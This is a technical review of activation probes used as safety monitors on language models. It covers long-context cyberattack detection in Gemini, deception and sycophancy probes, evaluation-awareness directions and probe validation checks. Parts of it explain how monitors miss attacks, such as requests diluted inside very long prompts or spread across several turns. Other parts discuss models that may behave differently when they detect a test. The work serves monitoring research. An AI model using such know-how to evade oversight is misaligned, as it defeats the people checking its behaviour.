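None of the texts in the high-stakes study was longer than about 4,000 tokens. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, researchers at Google DeepMind tested probes on prompts close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. The probes were meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training data included short prompts and conversations of several turns, but the researchers used no long prompts to train the probes or choose their thresholds.

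The researchers made long test prompts by combining a request with code repositories on a related subject. They placed attack requests before all the code, after all of it, or just before the last repository. The ordinary long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

The mean probe missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones. At that threshold, it flagged 0.9% of long attacks and 0.5% of ordinary long prompts, so it could hardly tell them apart. A 1,000-token request in a 900,000-token prompt has about 0.1% of the weight in the average.

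The attention probe missed 10.0% of short attacks and 87.9% of long ones. Its weights could in principle have picked out the request, but the softmax makes all tokens compete for the same total weight. Suppose 100 tokens reveal an attack, and *q* · *h* is higher by *g* at those tokens than at all the others. Their share of the weight is

100*e*ᵍ / (100*e*ᵍ + number of other tokens)

For the revealing tokens to get half the weight, the gap *g* must be 2.3 when there are 1,000 other tokens and 9.1 when there are 900,000. A probe trained on short prompts can classify them well with a gap of 2.3 or a little more, so training does little to push the gap up to 9.1. If *g* stayed at 2.3, the revealing tokens would get about 0.1% of the weight in the long prompt.

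In the paper's results, attention weighting produces no false alarms on ordinary long prompts but misses most attacks. This contradicts one statement in the paper, that attention weighting causes too many alarms on long prompts. Both results are consistent with the softmax diluting the signal across many tokens, which the paper also gives as a reason for replacing it.

### Rules that don't dilute

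One alternative came from earlier work on monitoring. It trains a mean probe, then computes a moving average of the token scores *s*ₜ when it reads a new prompt:

*e*ₜ = 0.5*s*ₜ + 0.5*e*ₜ₋₁

The passage score is the highest *e*ₜ. The newest token supplies half the moving average and the last four supply 94%, so code far from an attack can't dilute the attack's score. But the rule is close to taking the maximum, so it also tends to give longer texts higher scores.

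The Gemini researchers designed two further rules. Both first pass each activation through a small neural network, which gives a new vector *y*ₜ. MultiMax then keeps the highest token score for each head and adds up the results:

max (*v*₁ · *y*ₜ) + max (*v*₂ · *y*ₜ) + …

Each maximum runs over all tokens, so different heads can respond to different parts of a prompt. The other rule, the maximum of rolling means, applies attention weights within a moving window of ten tokens. If *s*ₜ is now *v* · *y*ₜ, the score of the window ending at token *t* is

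(*a*ₜ₋₉*s*ₜ₋₉ + … + *a*ₜ*s*ₜ) / (*a*ₜ₋₉ + … + *a*ₜ)

and the passage gets the highest window score. The weights *a* share the same softmax denominator, which cancels when one sum is divided by the other. The tokens in a window therefore compete only with each other, however much code lies outside it. Averaging within the window also makes the score less sensitive to one stray token, unless that token gets most of the weight.

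These were the error rates on short attacks, long attacks and ordinary long prompts:

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Trained with attention, scored with MultiMax | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
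| Trained and scored with MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Maximum of rolling means with attention | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

All the rules that take a maximum nearly eliminated missed attacks on long prompts, but most of them flagged far too many ordinary prompts. When a rule takes the maximum over 900,000 tokens, any one of those tokens can cause a false alarm. If each token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of setting off the probe, 59% of ordinary prompts of that length would do so. To keep the figure at 1.2%, the chance per token would have to be about one in 75 million. Neighbouring tokens resemble each other, so the real requirement is less extreme, but choosing a threshold on short prompts doesn't directly test for such rare events.

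Training and scoring with different rules made the false alarms worse. An attention-trained probe learns to down-weight misleading tokens through *q*, but MultiMax scoring does not use *q*, so those tokens can determine the result. Using MultiMax for both training and scoring cut false alarms on ordinary long prompts from 44.0% to 7.8%. Design details still mattered a great deal, since a version of the MultiMax-trained probe with 20 heads flagged 82.1% of those prompts.

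The researchers chose the rolling-means probe for further experiments. They trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. With this procedure, the rolling-means probe beat the ordinary attention probe in more than 99% of resampled comparisons. It was not clearly better than a design found by AlphaEvolve, an automated search system. The AlphaEvolve design missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of ordinary long prompts.

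An ordinary attention probe also worked once its training data included long prompts, so the softmax can handle them. The failure came from applying weights learned on short prompts to long ones. But the activations for the long training set didn't fit in the accelerators' memory, and moving them in and out raised the training cost 22-fold. The rolling window's main benefit is getting similar error rates without that cost.

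This result may not hold as well on real traffic, for two reasons. First, the training and validation data contained no long prompts, so the researchers presumably saw the problem on the long test prompts before designing rules to fix it. A fresh set of long prompts would give a more reliable estimate. Second, the test attacks were self-contained requests inserted into code, so the evidence was close together, which suits a ten-token window. A harmful purpose that emerges only from many separate steps could be harder to detect.

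Results on conversations in which an attack develops over several turns suggest that this difficulty is real. The rolling-means probe missed 26.3% of these conversations, compared with 3.0% on long prompts. Unfamiliar length alone doesn't explain the gap, because the training data included such conversations. The attention probe missed 35.9% of them and the mean probe missed 63.3%. The highest moving average missed only 5.4%, but it also flagged 75.4% of harmless conversations about security.

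The Gemini results differ from those of the high-stakes study, where the mean and softmax beat rules based on a maximum, but the two studies used different inputs and rules. The evidence in the high-stakes texts was often spread over a conversation of at most a few thousand tokens, while the Gemini test hid a short request in hundreds of thousands of tokens of code. The high-stakes study also used plain averages in its 40-token windows, with no learned weights. A rule's success in either study is therefore weak evidence that it will work in the other setting.

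### The same probes on three behaviours

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) probed Llama-3.1-8B for deception, high stakes and sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's false claim), keeping most of the procedure the same for each concept. They trained difference-of-means and logistic regression probes, each with last-token and mean pooling, and a one-head attention probe.

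Each probe pooled over a subset of tokens chosen for the behaviour it detected. The deception and sycophancy probes used only the assistant's reply. The high-stakes probes used everything except the chat template, which is the same for every text. Template tokens made up 53% of a typical training text, so excluding them removed a large source of dilution.

These are the AUROCs on test sets that differ from the training data:

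| Probe | Deception, same reply | Deception, different replies | High stakes | Sycophancy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference of means, last token | 0.959 | 0.669 | 0.687 | 0.879 |
| Difference of means, mean | 0.992 | 0.654 | 0.737 | 0.802 |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.818 | 0.554 | 0.686 | 0.847 |
| Logistic regression, mean | 0.974 | 0.706 | 0.774 | 0.825 |
| Attention | 0.989 | 0.657 | 0.755 | 0.861 |

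The attention probe came second or third on every set. This makes it a reasonable choice when nobody knows where the evidence lies, but a simpler rule can do slightly better when the location is known. The attention probe's flexibility also helped less on new data. On held-out high-stakes texts from the training distribution, it scored 0.996, compared with 0.993 for logistic regression with mean pooling, but on real conversations it scored 0.755, compared with 0.774 for logistic regression.

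The sycophancy data show why probing only the last token can work best. For example, a professor claims that Bishkek is in Germany and asks what the assistant believes. The candid and sycophantic replies are nearly identical until they name the country, so averaging includes many tokens that don't distinguish them. The final token comes just after the answer and can draw on it through attention. In one example, the attention probe put 38% of its weight on the repeated country name.

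A probe could also succeed here by detecting whether the reply repeats the user's claim. To discourage this, Bajwa and Poesio included replies that agree with true claims, which made up 29% of the candid training examples. A perfect repetition detector would still have an AUROC of about 0.855, because it would rank sycophantic replies above 71% of candid ones and equal to the rest. The best probe on held-out training topics scored 0.976, so it must have detected more than repetition. On the new topic, arithmetic, the best score was 0.879. If that set has a similar share of true claims, most of the score could come from repetition. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they didn't test for this shortcut separately.

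The deception results depended more on the test set than on the pooling rule. In the first set, as in the training data, both classes contain the same replies, and only the system prompt determines whether a reply is deceptive. This set has only 54 examples, so small differences between probes on it mean little. In the second set, the honest and deceptive replies differ, and no probe scored above 0.706.

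The high-stakes test set is one of the six from the earlier study, where the attention probe scored about 0.95 on it with a 70-billion-parameter model. Bajwa and Poesio attribute their lower score of 0.755 mainly to their smaller model. But in the earlier study, the attention probe averaged 0.887 over the six test sets with Llama-3.1-8B, only 0.029 below its average with the larger model. Other differences probably matter too, such as the use of 3,000 training messages instead of about 8,000, the choice of layer and the exclusion of template tokens.

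Pooling may also have affected the steering results. For deception and high stakes, the difference-of-means direction shifted the model's judgement of a text more than the other directions did. For sycophancy, the attention probe's *v* shifted it most consistently. But Bajwa and Poesio computed the competing directions from averaged replies, and averaging dilutes the one informative token. They didn't steer with the last-token direction, which had detected sycophancy best on the new topic, so the result doesn't show that steering requires learned weights.

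### Features that vary together

All these rules combine separate token scores, but a probe can also use the way features vary together. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, tested covariance pooling on a language model trained to forecast events. The probe learns two small sets of directions, *l*₁ to *l*ₖ and *r*₁ to *r*ₖ, and averages the product of scores for each pair of directions:

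*C*ᵢⱼ = ((*l*ᵢ · *h*₁)(*r*ⱼ · *h*₁) + … + (*l*ᵢ · *h*ₙ)(*r*ⱼ · *h*ₙ)) / *n*

A linear layer then turns these averages into a passage score. Suppose two features score (1, 1) and (−1, −1) at the two tokens of one text, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) at those of another. Both features average zero in both texts, but their average product is 1 in the first and −1 in the second, so covariance pooling can separate them. With one direction in each set, covariance pooling is the product rule that worked best for Finke and colleagues' stories. Sarfati and colleagues used the probe to predict whether a forecast would be correct. It ranked forecasts about as well as attention probes did, but its probabilities were more accurate. They differed from the actual share of correct forecasts by an average of 4.4 percentage points, compared with 9.3 for the model's stated confidence. In two other models, mean or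 attention pooling sometimes gave more accurate probabilities.

Attention probes can also give poor steering directions. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, compared attention probes with class averages as directions for making three models report a different colour for an object in a photograph. The attention probes succeeded in 3.7%, 61.1% and 3.7% of attempts. The class averages, computed from relevant image tokens after subtracting a global mean, succeeded in 84.7%, 88.4% and 95.7%. Projecting the probe directions onto their main shared components raised their success rates to 32.2%, 92.0% and 16.3%, but most of the gap remained in the first and third models. Savietto and colleagues suggest that the unmodified probes had learned shortcuts that separate the training images but don't match how the models represent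 colour. However, the probes were trained on scenes with several objects, while the averages came from images with only one, which probably made the colour easier to isolate.

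## Evaluation awareness: when the direction follows the framing of the prompt

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell whether a prompt comes from a test or from real use. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, the test is a poor guide to how it will behave elsewhere. Bajwa and Poesio left the chat template out of their averages because it is the same for every text. Researchers who study evaluation awareness often can't leave out the framing of a prompt, because the framing is what distinguishes their two classes.

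The usual probe is the difference between a model's mean activations on prompts that suggest a test and on prompts that suggest real use. Researchers score a model by how well its probe works on new prompts. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) scored 15 models this way and reported that the score rises with model size. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) applied a similar method to 11 models and found no general rise. In the Gemma 2 family, the best AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) tested whether the wording of the prompts could produce such disagreements.

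### The same requests in 36 pairs of wrappers

Noël wrote six evaluation wrappers, which announce a test, and six deployment wrappers, which describe ordinary use. One evaluation wrapper describes a trial environment and includes the sentence "Supervisors are observing this session as it happens." One deployment wrapper describes a private chat that nobody records or grades. Combining each evaluation wrapper with each deployment wrapper gives 36 pairs. The requests inside the wrappers were byte-for-byte identical, so only the wrappers could cause a difference between the classes.

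For each pair, Noël averaged the activations over the tokens of each prompt, excluding the start token and whitespace-only tokens. Noël then subtracted the deployment mean from the evaluation mean to get one direction per pair at every layer. The ten models had between 135 million and 7 billion parameters.

When two directions were computed from the same pair of wrappers, each using a different half of the requests, their cosine similarity was 0.9995. Directions from different pairs of wrappers had an average cosine similarity of 0.3749, an angle of about 68 degrees.

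Causal attention helps explain the near-perfect agreement within a pair. The wrapper comes before the request, so the activations at its tokens are the same whatever the request is. If a wrapper has 75 tokens and a request has 25, three quarters of the activations in the average don't depend on the request. A direction from a single request already had a cosine of 0.9925 with the direction from the full set, so adding more requests could hardly change it.

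Reading only the last token excludes the wrapper's tokens, but it doesn't solve the problem because attention can still carry their content forward. The cosine was 0.9835 within a pair and 0.3520 across pairs.

Each direction has a part common to all pairs of wrappers, a part specific to its evaluation wrapper and a part specific to its deployment wrapper. These parts made up 27.3%, 39.9% and 31.5% of the variance in the directions. If the specific parts are unrelated to each other, two directions should have a cosine of about 0.27 when their pairs have no wrapper in common, 0.67 when they share the evaluation wrapper and 0.59 when they share the deployment wrapper. Each pair shares its evaluation wrapper with five of the other 35 pairs, its deployment wrapper with another five and neither with the remaining 25. The predicted average cosine is therefore 0.375, which matches the measured value.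 The 0.27 figure is more relevant for two researchers who each write both wrappers from scratch.

By the same reasoning, averaging the directions from all 36 pairs would raise the cosine with the common part from about 0.52 to about 0.83. But even the common part may not represent evaluation awareness, because Noël's evaluation wrappers may share words about scoring and supervision that a real test wouldn't contain.

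### Datasets and concepts that depend less on one wrapper

The near-independence from the requests comes from this design. Manek used 203 synthetic questions with varied wording, such as one that asks whether the model knows it is being evaluated, and computed the direction at the token for the answer letter. Noël analysed that dataset and found that a direction from a single item had a cosine of only 0.138 with the direction from the full set, while directions from two halves of the set had a cosine of 0.931 with each other. Averaging over many items removes most of the peculiarities of individual items. But all the items share a question-and-answer format, so we can't tell from the agreement between the halves whether the direction depends on that format.

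The effect of prompt format also depends on the concept. *From Stories to Features* (2026) compares 1,036 concept directions across several prompt formats. Changing the format rotated the directions for register (the level of formality or style) but left those for content and emotion largely the same. The rotation was similar for many concepts, with ten principal components accounting for 71 to 75% of it, compared with 0.2 to 0.3% for a random shift.

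Truth directions depended more on whether the prompt contained an instruction than on how the instruction was worded. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), directions from prompts with differently worded instructions had high cosine similarities with each other, but mostly low ones with the direction from prompts without instructions. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares about 2,000 deception probes and attributes 70.6% of the variance in their performance to the design of the system prompt, considerably more than to the layer, the training data or the pooling rule.

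### A trend with model size that changes sign

Noël scored the directions on the 400 prompts that Chaudhary and colleagues and Manek had also used. The prompts come from the Situational Awareness Dataset, and half are labelled "evaluation" and half "deployment". The score is the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5 at any layer, so AUROCs of 0.7 and 0.3 both count as 0.2. Treating them alike makes sense if the direction's sign is arbitrary. The sign is hard to interpret in Manek's study, which fitted the direction at the answer token but scored new prompts by averaging over their tokens, and Manek warns against reading meaning into it.

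The table gives the scores of four Qwen2.5 models for three pairs that share one evaluation wrapper:

| Deployment wrapper | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log of model size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent in the middle of a task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Model behind an application | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

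Evaluation awareness would appear to grow with model size if only the first deployment wrapper were used, and to shrink if only the third were used. Across all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative.

Four models are very few for estimating a trend, so Noël checked whether the slopes were noise by computing them separately on two halves of the test prompts. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.78. The sign of the trend also depended on the wrappers in two other model families, though 67% of pairs gave a positive trend in Qwen3 and 83% in OLMo-2. Differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in scores in Qwen2.5, 3.2% in Qwen3 and 13.1% in OLMo-2.

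These results don't refute the trend that Chaudhary and colleagues reported. When Noël subtracted the part of each score that choosing the best layer would produce by chance, the correlation with model size fell only from 0.600 to 0.561. But this correction doesn't show whether the trend holds with other wrappers. Chaudhary and colleagues found a substantially higher AUROC for GPT-OSS-20B with its default chat template than with two alternatives.

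Invisible characters can change the result. At one point in Noël's project, saving the prompts in a spreadsheet format added a carriage return before each line feed. The text looked the same, but the tokenizer split it differently, and this alone reversed the sign of a headline result. Noël also tried 12 implementations that fit the published descriptions but differed in details such as the choice of layers and the treatment of white space. The choice of implementation accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other factor in that analysis.

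### What the words alone give away

A classifier that used only word counts separated evaluation prompts from deployment prompts in the 400-prompt test set with an AUROC of 0.993. Prompt length alone gave 0.595. The evaluation prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the deployment prompts are real user requests, so words such as "choice" and "would" were associated with evaluation, and words such as "write" and "message" with deployment.

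The word classifier's higher AUROC shows that the two classes differ so much in form that a probe could separate them without representing evaluation. It doesn't show that the probe relies on the same words. It also doesn't show that the word classifier is the better detector, because the classifier was trained on these prompts' labels and the probe was not.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated format from purpose by adding casual prompts from a test dataset and real requests rewritten as benchmark questions. She trained last-token probes on Llama-3.1-8B, with lengths matched between benchmark questions and casual requests. The table gives the share of each kind of prompt that the probes classified as evaluation:

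| Training data | Benchmark questions | Casual test prompts | Casual requests | Requests in benchmark format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark questions and casual requests | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four kinds | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The first probe was detecting the layout of the benchmark prompts rather than their formal language, since rewriting the casual requests in an academic tone barely changed its output.

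The second probe is much better, but it may not detect evaluation either. Its casual test prompts were opening lines from MuTual, a dataset for testing how well models understand dialogue, and a single opening line gives little sign of a test. The probe's training and test prompts came from the same sources, so it could have reached 100% by learning what MuTual dialogues look like. Testing the probe on a dataset not used in training would distinguish between these explanations.

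Matching the training prompts doesn't remove format differences from the test set. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) computed directions at the last token from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair said the model was talking to a real user, and the other said it was talking to an AI evaluator. The best layer had an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models tested. But the test compared ordinary user chats with an honesty benchmark, and these also differ in format. The choice of tokens mattered too. In the middle layers of a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model, scores averaged over tokens separated the two kinds of prompt, while last-token scores were at chance.

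### Why the chance level isn't 0.5

If two classes differ in many ways, even a random direction will tend to separate them to some extent. Let δ be the difference between the class means on the test prompts. For a random direction, Noël gives the approximation

expected *d′*² ≈ |δ|² / total within-class variance

If the squared difference is 6% of the total variance, *d′* is about 0.25 and the AUROC is about 0.57. Noël measured an average AUROC of 0.60 for random directions at a single layer.

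Choosing the best of many layers raises the chance level further. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), probes trained on shuffled labels had an average AUROC of 0.488 over all layers, but their best layer reached 0.622 in one of the 16 combinations of model and writing style. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) picked the best layer for random directions, as they did for their probe. The random directions reached 0.71 on one benchmark of regulatory violations.

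A fair comparison therefore needs a chance floor, the score that a meaningless direction gets under exactly the same procedure. Noël built one by randomly swapping which prompt in each matched pair counted as the evaluation prompt. If *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the activations for pair *i*, the meaningless direction is

*w* = (*s*₁(*a*₁ − *b*₁) + … + *s*ₙ(*a*ₙ − *b*ₙ)) / *n*

where each *s* is +1 or −1 at random. Repeating this 200 times gives the floor's mean and standard deviation.

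Noël compared real directions with their floors in 11 combinations of model and concept, covering evaluation awareness and the refusal of harmful requests. The real direction scored more than two standard deviations above the floor in only three of them. For four of the models in Manek's study, the floor's mean was between 70% and 116% of the published score, depending on the model and on which of two prompt formats in the released code Noël used. In the smallest Qwen2.5 model, the published score was 2.07 standard deviations above the floor with one format and 0.18 with the other.

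These directions scored little better on these prompts than meaningless directions did, so their scores are weak evidence either way about whether the models can recognise tests.

When random directions serve as the baseline for a probe, the spread of their AUROCs matters as much as the mean. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), 95% of random directions had AUROCs between 0.09 and 0.91 on a small set of matched texts. Reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.9 into 0.1, so the average over many random directions can be 0.5 even when most of them separate the classes well.

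### Sentiment directions in English, Hausa and Yoruba

Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, measured whether new texts would give the same direction. For each language, they had 100 pairs of messages, four on each of 25 topics. Each pair had a pleased and an annoyed message about the same topic. They chose a layer using ten topics, then randomly divided the other 15 into groups of seven and eight. They computed the difference of means in each group and took the cosine between the two directions. The split-half agreement is the average cosine over 100 such divisions. Keeping each topic within one group prevents a shared topic from making the directions look more alike.

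They tested three Gemma 4 models and AfroLlama, a model for African languages. These are the ranges over the four models for messages by native writers, with activations from the last token:

| Language | Tokens per word | Split-half agreement | Probe accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 1.14 | 0.737–0.870 | 0.967–1.000 |
| Hausa | 1.78–2.03 | 0.589–0.762 | 0.767–0.867 |
| Yoruba | 2.57–2.95 | 0.101–0.399 | 0.625–0.742 |

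Said and colleagues emphasise that the probes still predicted sentiment in Yoruba, where the directions varied greatly between halves. But accuracy also fell from English to Yoruba, so the table mainly shows accuracy and agreement declining together. Their results for averaged activations include a clearer example of high accuracy with low agreement. In English, AfroLlama had an accuracy of 0.917 but an agreement of only 0.463. At the last token, the smallest Gemma model had a higher agreement on Hausa, 0.703, but a lower accuracy, 0.767.

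A classifier can be accurate even when its estimated direction is unstable. Suppose the true direction separates the classes with a *d′* of 4, and the noise is equal in every direction. If two estimated directions each have a cosine of 0.6 with the true one and their errors are unrelated, the cosine between them is only 0.36. Each still separates the classes with a *d′* of 2.4, for an AUROC of 0.96. Both estimates would work as detectors on similar texts, but they would be an unreliable basis for claims about where sentiment lies in the model or for comparisons with another concept's direction.

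The accuracies are for logistic regression, but the agreement in the table is for difference of means. Logistic regression directions agreed less than difference-of-means directions in all 23 combinations of model, language and reading that Said and colleagues could compare. For the smallest Gemma model, in English at the last token, agreement was 0.516 for logistic regression and 0.858 for difference of means. The comparison favours difference of means because Said and colleagues chose the layers based on that method's agreement.

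Directions from the last token agreed better than those from averaged activations in every model for English and Hausa, but results for Yoruba were mixed. The paper doesn't establish why. The messages were at most 79 tokens, and the authors picked a separate layer for each reading, so the result may not hold for long reviews or stories.

Agreement falls as the number of tokens per word rises, but three languages are too few to establish that tokenisation is the cause. Training data also contains far less Yoruba than English, and the languages differ in many other ways. Testing the same language with different tokenizers, in models trained on the same text, would isolate the effect of tokenisation.

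High agreement can also come from a property other than the intended one. Said and colleagues computed a length direction by contrasting long and short pairs, and rejected layers where its cosine with the sentiment direction was 0.15 or more. Without this rule, they would have chosen layer 2 of AfroLlama for averaged Yoruba activations. Agreement there was 0.943 on the topics used for choosing the layer, but the cosine with the length direction was 0.997, so the direction found in both halves was almost entirely a difference in length. The oversized start token is a likely cause, because their averages included special tokens.

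### Four checks, in order

These studies suggest a procedure for validating a passage-level probe, starting with the check that takes the least effort. The researcher estimates the chance floor last because doing so means repeating every earlier choice.

1. **Compare the probe with word and length baselines.** Train simple classifiers on word counts and text length, using the same division into training and test texts as for the probe. *Represented but misread* (2026) also includes sequences of characters, statistics such as sentence length and punctuation, and averaged input embeddings. This check catches datasets that are too easy to show what a probe has learned. It misses cues that these classifiers can't represent, such as a topic expressed in different words. A tie doesn't prove that the probe relies on words either. In Sadhu and colleagues' tests on 11 datasets, their probe and a word-count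 classifier had the same average AUROC, 0.728. But the probe scored 0.783 and the classifier 0.523 on regulatory violations, while on legal questions they scored 0.549 and 0.865.

2. **Measure split-half agreement.** Divide the training texts by topic, author or source, compute a direction from each half and take the cosine. If the halves of one dataset agree with a cosine of *r*, two directions that each use as many texts as the full dataset should agree with a cosine of about 2*r*/(1 + *r*), so 0.4 becomes 0.57. This assumes that the errors in the two halves are independent. The check catches directions that depend on which texts happened to be in the sample. It misses anything the halves have in common, including length and the wrapper, which is how Noël's directions could agree at 0.9995. It also says nothing about whether two probes rank new passages alike, which needs a separate rank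 comparison.

3. **Change the framing and keep the content.** Recompute the direction with several new wrappers, and score the same passages in each of them. Noël estimates that comparing models requires about nine pairs of wrappers if the models differ as much as the published scores suggest, and more if they differ less. This catches directions and rankings that depend on one researcher's wording. It misses cues in the content, because the content stays the same. The opposite test covers some of these: change the part of the content that should matter and check that the score moves. Sadhu and colleagues deleted or replaced the rule that a text was supposed to comply with, and the accuracy of their probe didn't change. It was detecting something about the scenario, whatever the rule required.

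4. **Build a chance floor.** Shuffle the labels that define the direction, then repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer and pooling rule. This catches scores that come from trying many options or from classes that almost any direction can separate. Shuffling the test labels instead, with the direction fixed, answers a narrower question, because a random direction that picks up the format of the prompts could still pass. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) uses this second kind of floor but shuffles labels only among prompts of similar length. The link between length and label therefore remains in the floor, and a probe can't beat it by measuring length. Neither version catches every wrong cue. If all the positive texts came from one website, a probe that recognised the website would beat both floors. Random-weight controls wouldn't reliably catch it either, though span labels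 might.
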